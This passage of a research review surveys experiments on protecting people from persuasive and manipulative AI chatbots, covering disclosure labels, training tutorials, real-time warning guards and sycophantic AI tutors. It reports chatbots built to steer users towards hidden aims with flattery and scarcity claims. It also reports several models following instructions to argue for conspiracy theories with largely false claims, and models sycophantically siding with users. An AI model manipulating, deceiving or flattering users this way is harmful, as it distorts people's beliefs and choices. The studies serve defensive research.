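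Other studies have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. In another, people were more willing to act on legal advice from an LLM than from a lawyer, but only when they didn't know who had written it. So the effect of a label may depend on the subject, and on whether people would otherwise have assumed that a human wrote the text.

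*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared labeling a chatbot as an AI with disclosing its motive. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same notice plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

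| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" notice | 13.1 points |
| The notice, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

In every group, 98% or 99% of people knew that they had talked to an AI, so the notice gave them almost no new information. The disclosure of motive was new to them, and people who saw it looked for flaws more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. This fits the theory, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about these reactions after people had given their final opinion, so they cannot show that looking for flaws caused the resistance. A banner also repeated the message throughout the chat, so people were reminded of it as well as prepared in advance.

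Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. That disclosure made no difference in this experiment, and Article 50 doesn't require the one that did. The rule may still be right for other reasons, and labels could matter more in a social media feed, where readers often can't tell who wrote a post.

### Playing the part of an LLM

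LLMimic asks more of people than reading a warning. In this tutorial of about 15 minutes, described by Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, the user plays an LLM in training. The training has three stages:

- In pretraining, the user predicts which word comes next in a text.
- In supervised fine-tuning, the user answers questions by imitating model answers.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the user picks the better of two acceptable answers, as judged by a system that scores them.

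A score shows how well the "model" is learning. Some examples deal with persuasion, and in one the user produces messages about losing weight. The idea is that people who have seen how an LLM learns to please and persuade will be more willing to question what it tells them.

The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to LLMimic or to a video about the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means for no particular cause, and the third helped people book a hotel while favouring certain "Featured" hotels.

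People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of doing what the chatbot wanted (p = 0.045). That figure slightly overstates the drop in the share of people who complied. In the control group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. Cutting the odds by 42% would lower that share to about 22%, a reduction of about a third.

The estimate also has a very wide 95% interval, from a 1% cut to a 66% cut, so the true effect could be almost nothing. Participants knew the payments were imaginary, though the researchers asked them to behave as if the money were real.

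It is also unclear why the tutorial worked, if it did. It raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings did not predict who gave in. Trust in AI fell about equally in both groups. The tutorial may have just put people on their guard, in which case four sentences might have had the same effect in less time, but no experiment has compared the two.

### Discrediting the source in advance

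Another way to prepare people is to tell them that AI is an unreliable source. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Participants read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They then rated their agreement with statements like this.

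Before reading the article, some people read a passage explaining that LLMs pick up biases from their training data and can produce false claims. In both experiments, the passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views.

In the second experiment, some people read a correction after the article, which told them that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and described the main criticisms of the theory. The correction did reduce the article's influence. The table shows how much of that influence each measure removed, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

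| Measure | Share of the article's influence removed | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrediting AI in advance, first experiment | 11% | No |
| ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes | 10% | No |
| Discrediting AI in advance, second experiment | 30% | No (p = 0.07) |
| Correction afterwards | 43% | Yes |
| Both, second experiment | 76% | Yes |

The difference between 30% and 43% was far from significant (p = 0.41), so it doesn't show that correction works and preparation doesn't. The table gives better support for combining the two, because people who got both were not measurably more influenced than a control group that had never seen the misleading arguments.

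### Why warnings work in some settings and not others

Sample size explains part of the contrast. Disclosing the motive in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment had an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, and so did discrediting AI in the second experiment by Spearing and colleagues. The disclosure effect was clearly significant with about 500 people per group, while the discrediting effect fell short of significance with about 100. It would probably have been significant with 500. Sample size can't explain the whole contrast, though, because discrediting AI did almost nothing in Spearing and colleagues' first experiment, and the shopping study already had about 400 people per group.

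The warnings also differed in content. Spearing and colleagues first warned people about AI's competence, saying that it makes mistakes. Orchinik and Rand added that it may have a motive. In their second experiment, Spearing and colleagues also mentioned that malicious people can use AI to mislead, and the estimated effect was larger. The larger effect fits persuasion knowledge theory, but the second warning was also longer and described the kind of fake evidence the article then used.

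A third possibility is that warned people need an earlier opinion or choice to return to if they are to resist persuasion. In the political experiments, everyone stated an opinion just before the conversation, so a suspicious person could stick to it. Shoppers facing thousands of unfamiliar books had made no earlier choice, and they still needed the chatbot to find a book. Spearing and colleagues chose trickle-down economics partly because few people know it in detail or have a firm view on it, and they did not ask for opinions beforehand.

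If that is right, forewarning would help a voter more than a patient who has just heard of a disease. It could also mean that the political experiments overstate the protection, because people who have just rated their opinion may repeat the rating to seem consistent. Researchers could test this by asking only half the participants for their opinion in advance.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted the article may still not have known enough economics to see what was wrong with it. A warning gives people a reason to doubt an argument but doesn't refute it. According to inoculation theory, people need both a warning and a refutation, and the correction provided the refutation.

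The shoppers may have lacked something similar. A "Sponsored" label shows that someone paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot is playing down all the others. Salvi and colleagues think people may have noticed the label without connecting it to what the chatbot told them.

### Do people resist only what they should?

In the forewarning experiments, warned people changed their views less, but the AI was trying to change their minds in every conversation. Orchinik and Rand did not test the warning on an AI that was giving balanced or accurate information, so the experiments don't show whether warned people had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look at how warnings affect persuasion that benefits people.

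The one reassuring result reported is that the warning did not significantly lower general trust in AI (a change of −0.8 points out of 100, with an interval from −2.4 to 0.7). That makes a broad backlash against AI unlikely, but trust does not reliably predict what people do in a particular conversation. This warning reduced influence without significantly lowering trust, whereas in the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, trust fell but the article's influence did not fall significantly. Someone could trust AI as much as before and still reject a sound argument because a warning had primed them to look for a trick.

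The warning's effect also did not differ detectably between topics or between the fact-based and emotional versions of the housing conversation, so there is no sign that people became warier of emotional appeals while staying open to evidence.

People who had taken the LLMimic tutorial were less likely to comply in all three scenarios, including, discouragingly, the charity appeal. The groups were too small to say much about any one scenario, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether it is manipulative or legitimate.

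They also see signs of discernment. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity than the control group ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and the tutorial may have changed who refused. If it led people who would have given the charity only a few dollars to refuse, the average gift would rise even if nobody gave more.

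The other sign is that tutorial users rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did (6.2 compared with 5.3 out of 7). Fan and colleagues count this as a success because they class hotel recommendation as ethical persuasion. Yet the chatbot steered people towards featured hotels, partly with one-sided information and claims of scarcity. People who had learned to recognise steering should perhaps have trusted it less.

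The experiments on conspiracy theories come closest to testing how forewarning affects honest persuasion. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told believers that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell nearly as much as in the standard version. The notice didn't suggest that the AI might mislead them. People may be able to accept good evidence from someone they know wants to convince them, provided they aren't also warned to expect deceit.

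A better experiment would give people the same warning before they talked to either an AI that argues from accurate evidence or one that misleads. If the warning halved both AIs' persuasive effect, it would have made people harder to persuade without improving their judgement.

Openness can also hurt honest persuaders. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties for it. A health service that used a chatbot to explain vaccines and openly stated its aim might face the same reaction, while a fraudster would avoid it by disclosing nothing.

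### After the session ends

Orchinik and Rand, like Fan and colleagues, measured the effect in the same session as the warning or the tutorial. No one seems to have published a test of either defence after a delay. The effects of short prebunking lessons fade quickly, so four sentences may not protect anyone a month later.

A delayed test could measure whether someone who read the warning in January resists a new chatbot in March, which would make the warning a lasting boost. It could instead measure whether a conversation that people had just after the warning has less effect on their opinions months later. This second benefit may be hard to detect because the persuasion itself fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations with an AI, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a warning halved the effect at both times, warned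 and unwarned people would differ by only about one point at the follow-up.

A company could also show the warning before every conversation, so that nobody had to remember it. This would protect people at the time rather than prepare them in advance, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr mention the risk that people would stop reading the warning, as they do with cookie notices. A course might have a more lasting effect. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes letting learners experience an AI's failures, for instance by being wrongly flattered or confidently misinformed, but he supports the idea only with informal observations from his own teaching.

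When money is at stake, protection during the conversation may matter most. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave. Four and a half months later, it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But if the first donation had gone to a fraudster, the victims would still have lost their money, even though the AI's influence had worn off.

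## Do warnings during a conversation protect better than training?

A second AI system can watch a conversation and warn people when the chatbot tries to manipulate them. Unlike training in advance, this doesn't require people to remember a lesson, or even to suspect that anything is wrong. In two experiments from 2026, such warnings made a manipulative chatbot less influential. Only one of them also tested training, and its groups were too small to show which protects better. No published study seems to have checked whether people resist manipulation any better once the warnings stop.

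### A chatbot with its tricks labelled

Smith and colleagues built DISARM, an interface that adds warnings to a chat window. They tested it on 488 Americans, who asked a chatbot for advice on topics such as overwork or trusting companies with personal data. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer people towards a hidden, harmful aim. It could use 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeals to authority, and it backed off when someone resisted.

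About half the participants had an ordinary chat window. The others had DISARM, which interrupted them after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, they had four kinds of help:

- A tag under each manipulative reply showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social.
- If they clicked on the reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative words, named the tactic and explained how it might affect them.
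- The same view named the hidden incentive that the tactic might serve.
- A running summary, in the style of a nutrition label, counted the manipulative replies and listed the tactics and incentives so far.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should work through the weekend, and it replies that people with her talent never settle for "good enough". She would see a tag under the reply, and clicking it would show the compliment highlighted and labelled as flattery.

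Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation in which the chatbot tried to convince them of it. Ratings rose by 15.3 points without DISARM and by 3.3 points with it, which is 78% less. The 95% interval for the 12-point difference is about 8 to 16, so DISARM may have removed anywhere from half to all of the shift.

The percentage also depends on how much of the change in ratings came from persuasion. Participants discussed topics they had initially rated among their lowest, so those ratings might have risen somewhat anyway. If three points of the rise in each group would have happened without persuasion, DISARM removed nearly all of the persuasive effect.

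This reduction is much larger than the one of about two points that Orchinik and Rand achieved with a four-sentence forewarning. But their chatbots argued openly about politics, while this one gave personal advice with a hidden aim, so the two results don't show which method works better.

### The guard already knew the answer

Before each reply, the chatbot in DISARM wrote a plan with at most one tactic and one hidden incentive. The interface took its labels from that plan instead of detecting manipulation itself. Smith and colleagues did this to test the effect of warnings separately from the accuracy of a detector. A warning system in real use would have to infer the tactic and the incentive from the conversation, because a firm that sells risky investments will not hand over its chatbot's instructions.

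The researchers had first tried to build a detector that worked from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An LLM's labels agreed with theirs at 0.01 to 0.11, hardly better than chance. The disagreement between the two researchers is itself a problem, because nobody can train or grade a detector without knowing which replies it should flag.

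Naming the hidden aim may also account for much of the protection. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions alone halved its influence. Smith and colleagues tested all of DISARM's features together, so they cannot tell how well it would work without that information. A guard that could spot flattery but not its purpose might protect people much less.

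The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot, so people might have resisted good advice just as much if the tags had appeared under it. DISARM may also have made people more suspicious of AI assistants in general. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the trick to everyone, people who had used DISARM were less likely to think that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart (4.2 out of 7, down from 4.6). People without DISARM barely changed their view.

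### Warnings and training in the same experiment

*AI Watchdog* reports an experiment that compared warnings with prebunking. Its 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a week in Paris and then to research a work presentation about social media. At ten set points, the chatbot flattered them, favoured a brand, claimed to have human memories, slipped in a topic they had not raised, or gave harmful advice. Each time, participants chose whether to follow its suggestion. In one case, it praised a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than another nearby.

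The guard was a cartoon dog beside the chat window. It barked when a separate LLM detected one of these tricks, and a message showed the participant the name of the suspected trick and a question about the exchange, but no verdict. Unlike DISARM, this guard had to detect the tricks from the text.

The researchers randomly assigned 30 people to each of five groups. Two groups got the dog's warnings, and one of these had to write a reply to each warning before continuing. Two other groups read a briefing on the five tricks before they started, and one of these also had to write an example of a trick. The fifth group got no help. Participants in every group could flag a reply that seemed manipulative.

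| Group | Followed the manipulative suggestions | Flagged the manipulative replies | Difference in compliance from no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% | |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% | Not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Briefing and written example | 59.3% | 10.7% | Not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Warnings | 53.7% | 4.3% | Significant (p = 0.004) |
| Warnings and written replies | 63.0% | 0.7% | Not significant (p = 0.15) |

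The plain warnings had the clearest effect. Half the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got plain warnings.

The briefing alone lowered compliance by about 12 points, two thirds of the 18-point drop from plain warnings. The two groups differed by 6.3 points, with a rough 95% interval from 17 points in favour of the warnings to 4 in favour of the briefing. The table therefore doesn't establish that only warnings work.

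With 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences above about 0.7 standard deviations, slightly more than the briefing's estimated effect of about 0.65. A study would need around 165 people per group to reliably detect a six-point gap between warnings and training. People who had to write replies complied more than people who could dismiss the warning, but that difference was not significant either.

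Lower compliance is also not always an improvement. The hotel was a bad choice, but the chatbot might have flattered someone and then made a sensible suggestion. The tasks also included choices after ordinary replies, which could have shown whether warned people rejected honest advice too, but the researchers reported compliance only for the manipulative ones. They also counted unanswered choices as refusals, including 54 of the 300 choices at the very end of the two tasks. If warned people skipped more choices than the others did, the warnings would look more effective than they were.

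### Resisting without recognising

In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative reply. People who got plain warnings followed far fewer of the chatbot's suggestions than people without help, but flagged about as many of its replies. Afterwards, they were no more likely to think it had used manipulative tactics (3.1 compared with 3.5 out of 7, not a significant difference).

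Participants who got warnings may have noticed more manipulation than they flagged. Flagging took an extra click, and there was little reason to report a reply that had just triggered a warning. But their ratings after the chat, which didn't depend on flagging, show no sign of greater awareness either.

Recognising a trick did not reliably help people resist it. Those who scored better on a test of spotting misinformation flagged slightly more replies but followed just as many suggestions. Participants were most likely to flag the chatbot's claims to have human memories (14%), yet they followed 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims.

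For someone booking a hotel, resisting manipulation matters most. A man who hears the bark, hesitates and picks the cheaper hotel has saved money, even if he couldn't name the trick. But he may have learned only to hesitate when a dog barks. If a salesman phones next week and praises one hotel while making the other sound bad with faint praise, there will be no bark to warn him. A measure of compliance during the chat cannot distinguish him from someone who now recognizes the trick.

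People who used DISARM rated the chatbot's advice as more biased than the control group did (5.6 compared with 4.3 out of 7) and were less inclined to act on it (3.2 compared with 4.2). But they seldom confronted the chatbot. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages the DISARM users sent and found no pushback in about 40%, arguments with the content of the advice in 28%, and challenges to the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Perhaps a third of these messages came before the first warning, so the figures understate how often people objected once warned. People can also resist without objecting, by quietly discounting what they read.

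People who pushed back less moved further towards the chatbot's aim (r = 0.28). Arguing may have protected people, or those who were harder to persuade may have argued more.

### When the guard is wrong

In the group with plain warnings, the dog's detector missed an average of 1.3 of the ten planned manipulations. It also raised an average of 4.1 alerts, about a third of its total, on the 18 replies in which the researchers had planned no manipulation. Most of these were probably false alarms, because when two of the researchers checked a sample of such replies, each found manipulation in only 2%.

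False alarms would be far more common in everyday use, where most replies are presumably honest. If one reply in 100 were manipulative and the detector kept the same error rates, it would catch about nine of the ten manipulative replies in every 1,000. It would also raise about 220 false alarms, so about 96% of its alerts would be wrong.

*Feeling the Facts* (Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smartwatch that vibrated at false claims in short videos and briefly showed why they were false. The researchers had timed the alerts in advance, so the watch only simulated a fact-checker. The 34 participants watched videos with and without it. With the watch, their average belief in the false claims fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 7, while without it belief did not fall. Participants believed the true claims about equally in both conditions, and the watch did not make the task feel harder.

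The researchers also made the watch err on purpose. When it vibrated at a true claim, belief in that claim fell by about a point, whereas belief in other true claims rose by about 1.5 points. When it missed a false claim, belief barely changed, so the watch gave no protection, but people did not take its silence as proof that the claim was true. That finding is based on only 14 ratings.

Two participants used such a guard in different ways. One waited for the "lie detector" to buzz before moving on to the next video. Another, who had a background in physics, wondered why it had not buzzed at a man who said his car ran on radio waves. The second participant could catch the mistake because they could judge that claim without the guard.

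A larger experiment suggests that errors can eliminate the benefit. Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026), in *From TikTok to Telegram*, showed 18 social media posts, half of them false, to 1,004 Americans. Some people saw warnings that were always right, while others saw warnings that missed three of the nine false posts and wrongly flagged two true ones. Error-free fact-checks and error-free lists of a post's suspicious features made people rate false posts as significantly less accurate. Community notes, which other users write, had a weaker effect. None of the versions with errors had a significant effect.

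That does not prove the effect fell to zero. With about 33 people in each of 30 groups, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. A third of the false posts also had no warning, which would have shrunk the average effect even if people trusted the remaining warnings as much as before. Hartwig and colleagues also included more errors than recent detectors make, so that people would encounter several in 18 posts.

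Their error rate was 28%, though, which is not very different from the 19% of replies on which the dog's detector departed from the researchers' plan. The dog's warnings still changed people's choices. People may forgive a mistaken question more readily than a mistaken verdict, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

Training has the advantage that it does not depend on a detector. For that reason, Hartwig and colleagues tested inoculation only in a flawless version, a compilation of three of the videos by Roozenbeek and colleagues. They report no gain from it comparable to the gain from fact-checks. Trained people also make mistakes, but a manipulator can't remove all their protection by finding a phrasing that a detector misses.

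### Warning fatigue

People pay less attention to warnings they see often, which psychologists call habituation. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities deal with security alerts, reports that most quantitative studies have found users dismiss such alerts more often than they should, partly through habituation and partly because they misunderstand them. *Project Hermes* (2026) describes the same problem in hospitals, where frequent alerts, for instance about drug interactions, can cause clinicians to miss a critical one. Repeated false alarms also weaken people's response to later alarms, which *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) describes as the cry-wolf effect.

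DISARM and the dog were each tested in a single session, when the warnings were still new. *Safety Nudges* (2026) followed people for longer, using a browser extension that showed risk warnings in their own ChatGPT and Claude chats. But it compared one week with another, so changes in behaviour might reflect different tasks or people's growing awareness that the study was about risk. The paper calls for longer trials to find out whether people still heed useful warnings once the novelty has worn off.

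*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to measure fatigue. It splits the effect of a tool on experienced users, τ, into two parts:

τ = δ + Δ

Here δ is the tool's effect on first-time users, Δ is the change due to prior use, and τ is their sum. Suppose a warning keeps 18 in 100 first-time users from a bad choice, but only 10 in 100 people who have seen it every day for a month. Then δ is 18, Δ is −8 and τ is 10. Δ could also be positive if people learned when the warnings were usually right and followed them more often in those cases. The published experiments on manipulation warnings estimate only δ.

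Too much information at once is a separate problem from too many alerts over time. An early version of DISARM had a panel that listed every tactic so far, but most of the 12 people who tried it found it overwhelming or ignored it. Smith and colleagues replaced the panel with a summary that people could open when they wanted. They kept only one compulsory notice and delayed it until people had time to read the reply that triggered it.

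Designers can also limit how often warnings appear. *Project Hermes*, a system that checks health predictions from wearable devices, sends its users a question at most once a day. Such a limit means more missed cases. A guard has a threshold, as a person does, and raising it to avoid false alarms lets more manipulation through. For a guard against fraud, one missed case may do more harm than a hundred needless alerts, unless those alerts have already led the user to ignore it.

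Smith and colleagues also warn that a guard may make people feel safe enough to keep talking to a chatbot they should leave. They call this danger a "protective honeypot". Their experiment could not test for it, because participants had to send at least seven messages.

### Has anyone taken the guard away?

Researchers would have to test people after removing the warnings to find out whether the warnings strengthen people's own resistance as well as protecting them while present. None of these experiments reports such a test. Smith and colleagues and *AI Watchdog* both measured everything in a single session with the warnings in place.

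The smartwatch experiment came close, by accident, to testing whether warnings improve people's later judgement without them. Half the participants used the watch for the first set of videos and then watched the second set without it. Researchers could compare their unassisted judgement with that of people who had not yet worn the watch. Gupta and colleagues do not report that comparison, and it would be hard to interpret because each group had only 17 people and the groups watched different videos without the watch.

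The closest evidence is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, which found no lasting improvement in people's unassisted judgement. But the study's chatbot argued at length for the right answer, whereas a warning can leave the user to work out what is wrong.

### A guard that gradually withdraws

To find out whether warnings teach, researchers could withdraw them step by step, as a driving instructor does with advice. Over four weeks of practice conversations, the guard might work like this:

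1. In the first week, it names each trick and highlights the words.
2. In the second, it marks a suspicious reply but asks the user to find the trick before it shows the answer.
3. In the third, it stays silent until the user has decided what to do, then explains whether the chatbot was manipulating them.
4. In the fourth, it gives that feedback after only some of the conversations.

Users would have to know that the warnings were becoming rarer, or they might take the absence of one as approval. Hartwig and colleagues cite research in which warnings on some false posts made the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

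The trial would need four groups. The guard would be gradually withdrawn for the first group, while the second would get full warnings for all four weeks. The third would spend the same time on prebunking with practice, and the fourth would have the same conversations with no help. Several weeks later, everyone would talk to new chatbots without the guard. Some chatbots would use familiar tricks, some would use unfamiliar ones, and some would give honest advice that people ought to accept.

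| Result of the final test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both guard groups judge better than the group without help | The warnings taught people something |
| Only the gradual group judges better | People learned by practising as the help was withdrawn |
| All groups judge equally well | The warnings worked only while they were on |
| The group with constant warnings judges worse than the group without help | People had come to depend on the guard |
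| The guard groups reject more manipulative advice, but also more honest advice | People had become more suspicious |

Comparison with the prebunking group would show whether warnings or training leave people better prepared, which can't be learned from a test during the conversation. Written replies are also worth testing again in this setting. They did not clearly help people resist the chatbot in the *AI Watchdog* experiment, but Soderstrom and Bjork found that practice can improve learning even when it lowers performance at the time.

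To reliably detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 175 people per group at the final test. If half the participants dropped out before then, they would need to recruit about 1,400 people in total. They would also have to wait until after the final test to explain the tricks to everyone, because an explanation like the one Smith and colleagues gave at the end of their study also teaches people about manipulation.

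## Can people rely on an AI to teach them when to doubt AI?

An AI can teach people useful habits of doubt, but it is a poor judge of whether they should doubt it. In recent experiments, LLMs talked people into believing conspiracy theories about as easily as they talked them out of it. When an AI was always wrong, people learned to distrust it only if they got the right answers from another source. People therefore need checks that the AI doesn't control, and researchers have tested few of these.

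Suppose a bank offers its customers a free assistant that teaches them to spot bad financial advice. It explains hidden commissions and false urgency correctly, but takes every example from the bank's competitors. Customers may get better at seeing through other salespeople but also trust the bank's assistant more, even though everything it taught them was true.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

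Costello and colleagues, who had earlier used dialogues to talk people out of conspiracy theories, tested whether the same method could also talk people into them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then instructed an LLM to argue for or against the theory. The table shows how far average belief moved.

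| AI | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-4o was about equally persuasive whether it argued for or against a person's theory. Its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. Truth had an advantage only in producing large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

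Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it roughly 60% less effective at promoting the theories but barely affected how well it debunked them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard version's.

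An AI could still mislead people by using true statements to support a false conclusion. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instruction to promote conspiracy theories, and 41% to 89% of the claims they made in doing so were false. GPT-5.2 followed it in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions. All four companies have since released newer models, so these figures may not describe their current products.

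Users could not easily tell whether the AI was misleading them, and being misled did not put them off AI. In the first experiment, people rated the AI as about equally unbiased whether it had argued for their theory or against it. Trust in AI rose in both groups, and slightly more among those it had misled. Across all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the AI argued as instructed, trust was slightly higher among people who had heard the case against their theory.

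People who trusted AI more at the start shifted their views further toward its position, whichever side it took. The trust that helps someone learn from an honest AI tutor therefore also makes it easier for a dishonest one to mislead them.

### Undoing the harm

After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a new conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points lower than before participants talked to any AI. The correction also reversed the effect in the later experiments.

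This is encouraging, but the correction had advantages it would rarely have outside a laboratory. The correcting AI had access to the full conversation and the misleading AI's instructions. The researchers had also told people, just before the correction, that they had probably heard falsehoods.

Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately after the correction, so they don't know whether the false arguments later regained some of their influence. They also didn't test whether the experience made people better at resisting another misleading AI.

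### When the tutor chooses the examples

A tutor can also mislead people without arguing for anything. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that examples can mislead even a perfectly rational learner who doesn't know how the AI selected them.

Imagine a woman who wonders whether all emotional appeals for money are tricks or only half of them are. She thinks both equally likely. Her tutor shows her five emotional appeals, and all five are tricks. By Bayes' rule, she should update her odds like this:

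new odds = old odds × P(examples if all are tricks) / P(examples if half are tricks)

If the tutor had picked the five appeals at random, she would be right to become 97% sure that every emotional appeal is a trick. Five tricks would be certain if all appeals were tricks, but would have only a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance if half were, so her odds would go from 1:1 to 32:1. But her tutor shows only tricks, which she hasn't accounted for. She would have seen five tricks in either case, so she should still be only 50% sure.

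Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. Many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". After each guess, an AI showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

When the number sequences came from a random list, 29.5% of people found the rule, but only 5.9% found it when ordinary GPT-5.1 chose the sequences. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as a version told to be agreeable. If someone guesses "up by two" and the AI offers 8-10-12, the example seems to confirm the guess, although it fits the true rule just as well.

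Contradicting people did not fully solve the problem. When an AI chose sequences to disprove each person's guess, 14.1% of people found the rule, about half as many as with the random list. A tutor that teaches people to spot manipulation might likewise do better to draw examples from a broad, independently chosen collection than to pick ones that contradict each learner.

Experiments on media bias suggest that the quality of a teacher's examples affects how well people later do without help. In *Enhancing media literacy*, participants learned from news sentences labelled as biased or unbiased, then judged unlabelled news on new topics. Labels from humans improved their judgement by 0.42 standard deviations and labels from an AI by 0.23. Labels that marked biased phrases in politicised terms made people less accurate.

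An AI that looks for bias may also find too much of it. In *Plausibility Machines*, Wessel, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) had 504 Americans rate a news article before and after reading an explanation of its bias. Explanations generally brought people's ratings closer to those of experts. But when an article had little or no bias, LLM explanations led people to see bias that wasn't there. The researchers had asked the model to identify bias, and it did so even in these articles. An AI tutor told to find manipulation could likewise teach people to suspect it where there is none.

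The slant may also be political. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that LLMs tend to favour one side through uneven caveats, emphasis and scrutiny rather than open argument. If an AI tutor picked apart only one party's speeches, a student might conclude that only that party manipulates people. To notice the slant, the student would have to compare how the tutor handles similar speeches from both parties, which few students would think to do.

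### An assistant that agrees too readily

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. A sycophantic assistant may never promote a belief of its own, but it gives people no practice in having their views challenged and may make them more certain of what they already believe.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 LLMs 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writers 51% of the time on average.

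In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic AI were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who talked to a less agreeable version. Across the experiments, people still trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more eager to use it again.

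Sharma and colleagues (2026) found something similar in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. As Komissarov summarises their results, fewer than one conversation in a thousand had serious potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this potential. If developers train models to earn good ratings, they may reward the behaviour a good tutor should avoid.

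Weeks of using a sycophantic AI may also make people more inclined to turn to it for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 Americans discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. By the end, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral AI. But their intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong, was no different (d = 0.01).

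The strongest evidence against the usual worry comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Its 1,500 participants made choices in tasks such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding.

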